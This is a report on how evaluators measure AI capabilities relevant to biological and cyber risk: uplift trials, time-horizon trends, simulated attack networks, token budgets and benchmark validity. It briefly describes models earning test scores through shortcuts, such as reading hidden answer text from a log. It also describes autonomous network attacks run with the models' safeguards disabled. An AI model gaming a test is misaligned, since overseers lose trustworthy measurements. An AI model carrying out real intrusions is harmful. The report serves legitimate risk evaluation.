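The computer study had a weaker design, with 57 participants, ten of whom alternated between working with and without AI. The gain also depended on what the group without AI had to work with. On one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and people without AI did about as well as people with it. Still, the contrast with the laboratory study is large, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the two studies as a sign that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

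One obvious explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill and a trained eye. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Hong and colleagues add that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. The computer study also supports this, since models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

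A later analysis shows that the models also contributed to participants' failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations on behalf of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces from a list. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those instead. Only 29 made their final attempt with pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate of the hands-on work could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

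The people who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. But some of the gap came from computer work that a cheap benchmark could have covered if it had used the vague requests that novices type. The mid-2025 models handled such requests poorly. Even *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark for planning this kind of DNA work, gives the model a single fixed request from a scientist and no chance to ask questions.

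The SecureBio and RAND analysts also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, and a new trial could well show a larger effect.

### Assembling a suite

Evaluators usually combine tasks into a suite so that a decision doesn't depend on a single task. Irregular recommends that the tasks cover whatever might affect a model's performance. In tasks about finding security flaws, that includes the type of flaw, the programming language and the kind of service under attack. Even adding irrelevant information to a task can change how often a model succeeds.

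Some tasks should also overlap by testing the same skill, because a capable model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to that skill. If this happens on 20% of tasks and the failures are independent, the model would fail all three of a set of similar tasks less than 1% of the time. Overlap also guards against lucky successes. Custom-made, well-tested tasks are expensive, though, so evaluators have to trade quality against quantity. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that a large set of good tests can detect even subtle differences between models, although each test is noisy.

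The tasks should usually include some that are easier than the level of concern and some that are harder. For the insider, that level was a 10% success rate on a network with certified security products. Easier versions might use an undefended network, then one with basic antivirus software. If models begin to succeed on these, officials know that the capability is approaching. A harder version, with a security team watching the network, would show how far past the threshold a model has gone. Without it, a model that barely reaches the threshold and one that is far more dangerous could get the same score.

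Partial credit gives warning before a model can complete a whole task. Evaluators can set checkpoints, such as reaching a second computer, and record how many the model passes. In the laboratory trial, counting completed steps revealed a benefit that counting finished workflows did not. When one failure ends the attempt, however, checkpoints don't show whether the model could have managed the later steps. The simulator in *BenchBench-Cloning*, for example, reports only the first error that blocks the work. Evaluators can test later steps by starting some attempts partway through. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they gave participants ready-made DNA for the virus task, so that those who failed to assemble DNA could still succeed at it.

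Irregular advises estimating a suite's shelf life before building it, and planning for its upkeep. Harder tasks extend the shelf life. Randomly changing details between runs also helps because it makes memorised answers less useful, but too much change makes the suite inconsistent. Officials who are not specialists also need to understand the results, and several separate scores are often more useful to them than one average.

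### Calibrating frequent tests with rare ones

Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, far too little time for a trial like the one in Cambridge. METR proposes running benchmarks on every model and large trials about every six months, using the trials to check what the benchmark scores mean.

Evaluators would run the same suite on the models used in each trial. Suppose one trial's models score 30% on a biology suite and make novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, while the next trial's models score 60% and make them three times as likely. If a developer then finishes a model that scores 55%, officials can provisionally assume that it makes novices slightly less than three times as likely to succeed. A score of 85% would be above the range the trials have covered and should prompt an early trial. Transcripts from each trial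 can also improve the suite by supplying realistic requests from novices and showing where models gave bad advice.

METR's proposal comes from someone who helped run the laboratory trial, but there is independent evidence that such trials can correct expert opinion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters and 47 biosecurity and virology experts to predict the results. The forecast success rates for the three core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were much too high, and so was the expected benefit from AI.

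However, a trial of the same size would calibrate a benchmark poorly, because an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is too wide to show whether a given score corresponds to no help or to a large improvement. Future trials need more participants, easier tasks or finer measures of progress. METR says adding another AI model to a trial is straightforward once participants have been recruited, but dividing the same people among more models would make each estimate even less certain. METR regards skilled staff as scarcer than money, since the first trial took four people more than a year.

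The proposal also assumes that a developer can correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model offered through an online service is more dangerous than its test scores indicated, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so before releasing a model for download, a developer should either wait for a trial or assume that the model is as helpful as the upper end of existing estimates.

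## Keeping results comparable from year to year

A government that wants to estimate its warning time needs a series of comparable results. Evaluators struggle to provide one because they often change their tests. They replace tasks that every model can solve, and they give newer models better tools and more computing time. If a score rises from 30% to 50% after such changes, officials can't tell how much of the increase comes from the model.

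A percentage score also depends on the tasks in the test. A model that scores 50% on easy hacking puzzles may be less capable than one that scores 10% on hard ones. Evaluators can reduce this problem by measuring difficulty in a unit that means the same thing in every test. METR measures it by the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

### From task times to a growth rate

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the calculation in March 2025, and other evaluators have since adopted it. It has four steps:

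1. Skilled people do the tasks, and the evaluator records how long each one takes.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. The evaluator fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50% or 80%.
4. After repeating this for the leading models of each period, the evaluator fits a growth rate to their horizons and release dates.

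The curve in the third step is a logistic function:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from 5 to 10 minutes lowers the model's odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from 5 to 10 hours.

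The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. P equals 0.8 when the exponential term is 0.25, which means that b(ln h − ln t) equals ln 4. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, or 30 minutes. If b is 0.5, it is a sixteenth as long, or 7.5 minutes. When b is the same for every model, the two horizons grow at the same rate.

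The fourth step usually assumes that the horizon grows exponentially. After m months, the horizon is the starting horizon × 2^(m/D), where D is the doubling time in months. METR's original trend, which starts with models from 2019, had a doubling time of 196 days.

The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty increased roughly as METR assumes. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress could look unusually fast while the leading models are crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, so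 officials should be wary of extending the trend beyond it.

The human timings are another source of error. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even when few people tried the task. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. If the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

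Doubling times are more robust because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged, though an error that affects only the long tasks would change it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. For now, a government can trust a doubling time more than a statement that a model handles, say, four-hour tasks.

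### The AI Security Institute's cyber series

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the method to hacking. Its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, describes a suite of separate tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The post focuses on the 80% horizon.

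AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model reads or writes, so the limit caps how long the model can work. AISI estimates that under these conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble those in the suite.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. The British government announced this figure in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start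 of a faster trend.

The revision makes a large difference to planning. Starting from 16 minutes, one year of growth at each rate gives:

16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes

16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes

After two years, the horizon would be about two hours at the rate estimated in November and more than nine hours at the rate estimated in February. If the February estimate was right, a government that used the November estimate to decide when to start preparing would start much too late. AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

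Other series also show rapid growth. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, followed METR's method in a cyber study that tested ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time in METR's November 2026 update as roughly 3.6 months, with the best models completing tasks that take a person about a working week.

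| Series | Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software | Original trend, from 2019 | 7 months |
| AISI, cyber | November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, cyber | February 2026, from late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's data analysed by AISI, software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, software | November 2026 | 3.6 months |

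The two Lyptus figures come from the same study, so the difference between them shows how much the starting date matters. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should therefore give the period it covers. The series are not fully independent, because they share a method and test many of the same models. But they agree on a doubling time of less than six months in recent years, so the fast growth is unlikely to be specific to AISI's tasks.

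### Where the cyber series is weak

AISI acknowledges several problems. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A larger sample might include long tasks that models find much harder or easier. The trend also depends on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them changed the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. (This check excluded Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.)

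The most serious problem is saturation, when models score so high that a test can no longer be used to distinguish them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

Fitting the logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model fails half of the four-hour tasks, the curve has a clear midpoint. If it solves every task, and the longest takes 12 hours, then a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200. AISI says that success rates without the token limit are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

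### The simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The first two were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network, and no security team responds. AISI has too few ranges to estimate a time horizon from them, so it counts the steps a model completes.

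*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached step 22. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

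Models soon passed these limits. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. A newer version then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI points out that both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so a government that tests only new products could miss a jump in capability between releases.

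By December, AISI had a much harder range, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

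The result is strong evidence of progress since April, but it is hard to compare with the earlier series because AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on both ranges allow a partial comparison. It had posted the best result on The Last Ones a few months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so its failures on Zero Energy suggest that the new range is harder. Because it scored zero, however, its result doesn't show how much harder.

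According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The next version of the test will measure breaking into the network separately from moving around inside it.

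As of early December 2026, AISI had not published a new headline doubling time since its 4.7-month estimate. Its newest ranges show that models have advanced well beyond those behind that estimate, and Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no sign of a slowdown. METR's 3.6-month estimate also makes it less likely that April was an isolated jump, although it covers software work in general. A government planning today should treat 4.7 months as out of date and probably too long.

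### Fixed conditions or best elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing budget that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's ability. AISI keeps one part of it, a 2.5-million-token limit, fixed so that it can compare this year's models with last year's. Real attackers have no such limit. AISI found that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, and most serious attackers would spend more than that.

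AISI explains that low token limits made little difference until recently, because many models soon got stuck and a larger budget mostly added cost. Newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

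A fixed token limit particularly affects long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person would take. A model may run out of tokens on an eight-hour task it could otherwise have finished, but have plenty for a ten-minute one. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours.

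The limit also affects the growth rate. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. As an illustration only, a trend with a doubling time of 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months if it became 60% steeper, though the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period. Keeping conditions fixed therefore doesn't guarantee a correct rate, because the result only reflects what models can do with that budget. What a well-funded attacker can do may grow much faster.

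Reporting only the best result anyone can obtain would be a mistake, because it hides how much of a gain came from better tools. Suppose last year's model scored 30% and this year's scores 60% with better tools. If the evaluator gives last year's model the new tools and it scores 45%, half of the 30-point increase came from the tools. Without that rerun, officials would attribute the whole increase to the new model. They might then expect the next model to bring the same gain, even if the tools stay the same.

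Evaluators should report both a fixed-budget result, which shows how models compare under the same conditions, and a best-elicitation result, which is the better guide to present danger. A ministry deciding whether hospitals need emergency security work this month should use the best-elicitation result. It should also use that result when judging whether a model is safe to release, since a low score with a small budget may only mean that the test stopped too soon.

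AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows performance at every token budget. If the curve has flattened by the end of the test, more tokens would probably add little, but if it is still rising, the score is a lower bound. An evaluator can get results for every budget from the same run by recording when the model solves each task. In a run of up to 50 million tokens, for example, a task solved after 2.5 million would count as a failure at a 2.5 million limit. The result at the lower limit is somewhat uncertain, because a model that knows it has a small budget may work differently.

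Larger computing budgets matter less for some tests. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. A government tracking several risks may therefore need high-budget tests for cyberattacks but not for medical advice.

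The fixed-budget results remain useful for some decisions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses them to estimate how long models that anyone can download take to match the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' own services. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have before attackers can run similar models without safeguards.

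### Replacing a saturated test

Once models solve nearly every task in a test, evaluators have to add harder ones. If they simply switch to a new test, they lose the trend. They can preserve it by testing some of the same models on both the old and new tests.

Suppose model A has a horizon of two hours on a suite of tasks. The evaluator then replaces some of the tasks, and on the new suite A has a horizon of three hours and a newer model, B, has one of 12 hours. The improvement from A to B is fourfold on the new suite, where both models did the same tasks. Comparing B's result with A's original two hours would suggest a sixfold improvement. The evaluator can publish the new series from A onwards and note that the old figures were about a third lower.

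METR made a similar revision in January 2026, adding longer tasks, removing flawed ones and re-estimating many models. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) joins their old estimates to the new ones for later models. The combined trend had the same doubling time as the original, 196 days. This is reassuring about the long-run rate, but the estimates for recent models changed more. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that the revision made recent progress look much faster. The long-run average does not show this change because it includes several years of slower growth.

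METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite as nearly saturated only weeks after its introduction and says that METR needs still longer tasks. METR added some in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published that month, also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are difficult to time because an expert needs a week to complete a week-long task, and a reliable average requires several experts.

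Evaluators can also keep a fixed group of tasks within a growing suite. AISI now has 96 cyber tasks in its suite but uses a subset of 70 for historical comparisons. As a check, it repeated its comparison of downloadable and closed models with all 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens, and each downloadable model still matched the same closed models. The fixed tasks will eventually saturate, so evaluators need to introduce new ones while the old ones still distinguish between models.

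Evaluators can retest an old model only while someone can still run it. Developers often withdraw or change models they offer online. AISI observes that nobody can do this to a downloaded model, so these models are useful as permanent reference points. An evaluator could keep several, from weak to strong, and run them on every new suite. Evaluators also need to keep the original prompts and tools, since a different setup can change a score as much as a different model.

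Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results at four levels of difficulty in FrontierCyber, a suite that uses real software and hardware:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges leave room to measure future models, but the difficulty levels are not a reliable scale. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. An evaluator who wants to link this suite to another should estimate each challenge's difficulty from how models perform on it, not from its label.

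When a test is already saturated, the time and money a model needs to solve it may still show progress. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but Constantin reports that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Costs also depend on the prices developers charge, so they are a stopgap until AISI has a harder range.

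### Linking benchmarks with statistics

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has extended the idea of overlap to many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined existing results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Few of those models took all the same tests. The method gives each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its basic form:

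expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This method uses the time-horizon curve but replaces human time with estimated difficulty. A computer searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In an invented example, three models each take an easy test, a hard test or both. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

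| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 90% | 20% | 2.2 |
| C | Not tested | 60% | 4.0 |

Model B took both tests, so we can use its scores to estimate that the hard test has a difficulty of about 3.6. This puts C at 4.0 on the same scale as A, although A and C have no test in common. The formula also predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test. That would be only eight points above B, while B scored 40 points above A, so progress would seem to have nearly stopped. On the common scale, the two improvements are similar, at 2.2 from A to B and 1.8 from B to C.

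The method takes little effort because it uses existing scores. It can't compare two groups of tests unless some model has taken tests from both, and the comparison is weak if the shared models score near 0% or 100%. Ho and colleagues also accept that one number oversimplifies what a model can do. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and evaluators may run the same benchmark differently.

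Ho and colleagues suggest that the index could give early warning if AI progress suddenly sped up, for instance because AI systems had begun to automate AI research. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. If the index worked as well on real data, a government could learn of an acceleration before its next annual review.

The delay may well be longer in practice. The leading models have improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three months after the rate doubled, they would be only 0.15 units above the old trend, a quarter of that difference. To notice such a small change, Epoch would need several new models in those months and consistent testing conditions. The simulations also assumed a single, sudden acceleration, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a real one might be more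 gradual. Larger token budgets could produce a false alarm, since they raise the scores of new models more than those of old ones. Before acting on a signal from the index, a government could ask evaluators to retest a few older models under the new conditions.

The index is also too general to track a particular risk. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index. A high position on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can do a particular job well or hack a network. A government worried about cyberattacks could apply the same statistical method to cyber benchmarks alone, but it would have fewer tests to link and would need evaluators to run enough of the same models on each.

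## Whether a rising score means a rising risk

Scores don't measure harm, even when they are perfectly comparable over time. An official who treats a rising score as evidence of rising risk is inferring that models have improved at the tested ability and that this improvement leads to more harm outside the test. Either inference can be wrong. A model may have learned the answers to a hacking test without becoming a better hacker, or it may have become a better hacker while companies started fixing their software faster, which could keep harm from rising.

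### What makes a test valid

A test is valid if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Psychologists developed this idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Someone judging an AI test can ask whether its tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure, whether the score reflects that ability or something else, and whether the score predicts what happens outside the test.

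In the test for an insider at an infrastructure operator, a model must move through a network and cause damage. If every task used the same kind of network, the test would cover only part of this ability. If models failed mainly because they got the answer format wrong, the score would partly reflect how well they follow instructions. And if high-scoring models didn't help real developers on a real network, the score would predict little.

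In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks for problems of this kind. The benchmarks came from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Present some evidence that it is valid | 53% |
| Compare it with a more realistic setting | 31% |
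| Report uncertainty or use statistical tests | 16% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 53% figure includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, so it is generous. The 16% figure matters most for trends. A score near 50% on a sample of 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a reader who sees only the scores may mistake chance variation for progress.

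These percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, and government test suites may be better. Epoch's reviews of further benchmarks, published in October 2026, give some sign that the problem has continued. Epoch verified one benchmark, rated three as flawed, and lacked enough information to judge another four (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

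### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a test's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination is more likely when benchmarks reuse old material, and Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks did.

Contamination can create a trend where none exists. Suppose a test has 40 public puzzles, and two models can each solve 30% of puzzles they have never seen. Last year's model saw the solutions to four puzzles in training, and this year's saw the solutions to 12. If both models remember what they saw, their expected scores are:

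last year: (4 + 0.3 × 36) / 40 = 37%

this year: (12 + 0.3 × 28) / 40 = 51%

The score has risen by 14 points, but the ability to solve new puzzles has not changed. A fixed public test tends to get easier every year because solutions accumulate online. This is a serious drawback of keeping the same tasks to preserve a continuous series of scores.

Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new tasks of similar difficulty and comparing scores on the old and new tasks. They can also change details that shouldn't matter. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. A drop after such a change suggests the model was partly relying on the familiar wording. Gekker and colleagues advise keeping tasks out of training data,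 which usually means keeping them private. This makes it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the tasks.

### Shortcuts that earn the score

Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks score at least some answers by checking for an exact match. Exact matching is easy and consistent, but it doesn't measure how the model reached the answer. In many hacking tests, the model must submit hidden text to prove that it broke in. If the evaluator accidentally leaves a copy of the text in a log file, a model that finds it can get full marks without breaking in.

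Better models are probably better at noticing mistakes in a test that allow shortcuts, so shortcuts may also exaggerate progress. Evaluators can catch many shortcuts by reading a sample of the successful attempts, and then have to decide whether the same shortcut would exist outside the test. A model that finds a password left in a log file has shown a relevant skill, because a real attacker would use the password, but finding the evaluator's hidden text shows much less.

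The score can also depend on abilities the evaluator never intended to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a particular format, and complicated instructions can lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. If last year's model knew how to exploit a flaw but formatted its answer wrongly, and this year's model gets both right, the score rises only because the formatting improved. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether models can follow the format, and allowing retries.

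### Tasks only loosely tied to the danger

Even when a model solves every task without cheating, its score can reveal little about the risk. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score doesn't show how well it would handle larger ones. Similarly, a hacking task with one planted flaw and no security team leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult.

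Evaluators often know this but choose tasks that are easy to build and grade. At the National Academies workshop, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people usually measure what is easy to measure instead of what is most important. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology described how this can affect the law. New York City requires companies to audit automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When campaigners asked why the law left out disability, they were told it would be too hard to measure.

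For the same reason, SaferAI had to use hacking puzzles as a proxy for phishing. A government should give a rising score on those puzzles much less weight when judging the risk from phishing than when judging the risk from attack steps that exploit flaws.

### Scores that follow general ability

More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so it is hard to tell what a specialised test adds. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) condensed many models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of general ability and compared it with scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores closely followed general ability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

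Kearns later examined what the general measure consists of by analysing a large set of published benchmark results with the statistical methods psychologists apply to human intelligence tests. One dominant factor explained much of the difference between models, but it appeared to be mainly a proxy for their size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several distinct abilities and those abilities affect the scores. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that did not separate size from ability in this way. This suggests that specialised tests can measure something beyond general ability, though an evaluator has to separate the two.

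One way to interpret a rise in a specialised score is to predict the score from general ability and compare the prediction with the actual result. Suppose a cyber score rises by 20 points in a year, when the improvement in general ability predicted a rise of 18. A cheaper general index would have given almost the same warning. If the predicted rise was only 5 points, something specific to hacking or to the test explains most of the increase. The developer may have trained the model on security work, or the answers may have leaked.

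A score that follows general ability can still indicate danger. If the skills needed to build a worm all draw on general coding ability, as Halstead and Righetti believe, a hacking score that rises along with other test scores may correctly reflect a growing threat. Its close link with general ability is a reason to doubt that the test adds information, but not to assume that the risk is constant.

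### Two models that tie on an index

Models with similar general scores can also differ by subject, and Epoch has begun to show this by publishing separate indices for some subjects. Lee compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On Epoch's rescaled index, GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). Someone worried about AI-written malware might care more about the software engineering scores.

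Epoch's tests of AI models on its own work differ even more from ordinary benchmarks. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give reasons why benchmark scores overstate what models can do at work. Many benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on a benchmark.

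In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Few benchmarks whose questions have a single correct answer would reveal these weaknesses. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre, so results varied even among one employer's tasks.

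The 17-point gap is uncertain. If the November round had about as many tasks as October's, each task was worth roughly nine points of the average, so two tasks could account for the whole difference. The scores also depend on the judgment of Epoch's staff, who graded the work by hand against their own expectations.

Another test that month even put the models in a different order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. The tests lack what Wallach calls "convergent validity", which is agreement between different tests of the same thing, probably because performance at "real work" depends so much on the kind of work. A government that wants to know about attacks on hospitals should therefore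 pay for realistic tasks based on those attacks, rather than rely on a general test of office work, however realistic.

### Setting the cyber trend beside recorded attacks

Cyberattacks are the best case for comparing a capability trend with harm, because both have changed quickly. AISI's cyber series shows rapid growth in capability, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations deal with attacks, described a similar leap in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

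The number of recorded serious attacks does not follow this trend closely. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, about four a week, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said at the agency's 2026 conference that the rate had been relatively steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The count had more than doubled when models were much weaker, then levelled off while AISI's estimates were rising fast. Most of the incidents by then came from hostile governments, which already have skilled hackers and may gain less from AI.

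In November, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that directs an AI model through an attack, much of it originally built for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no capabilities a typical attacker lacked. The tools were faster, more thorough and cheap to run. Many attackers used inexpensive downloadable models or bought access from illegal resellers.

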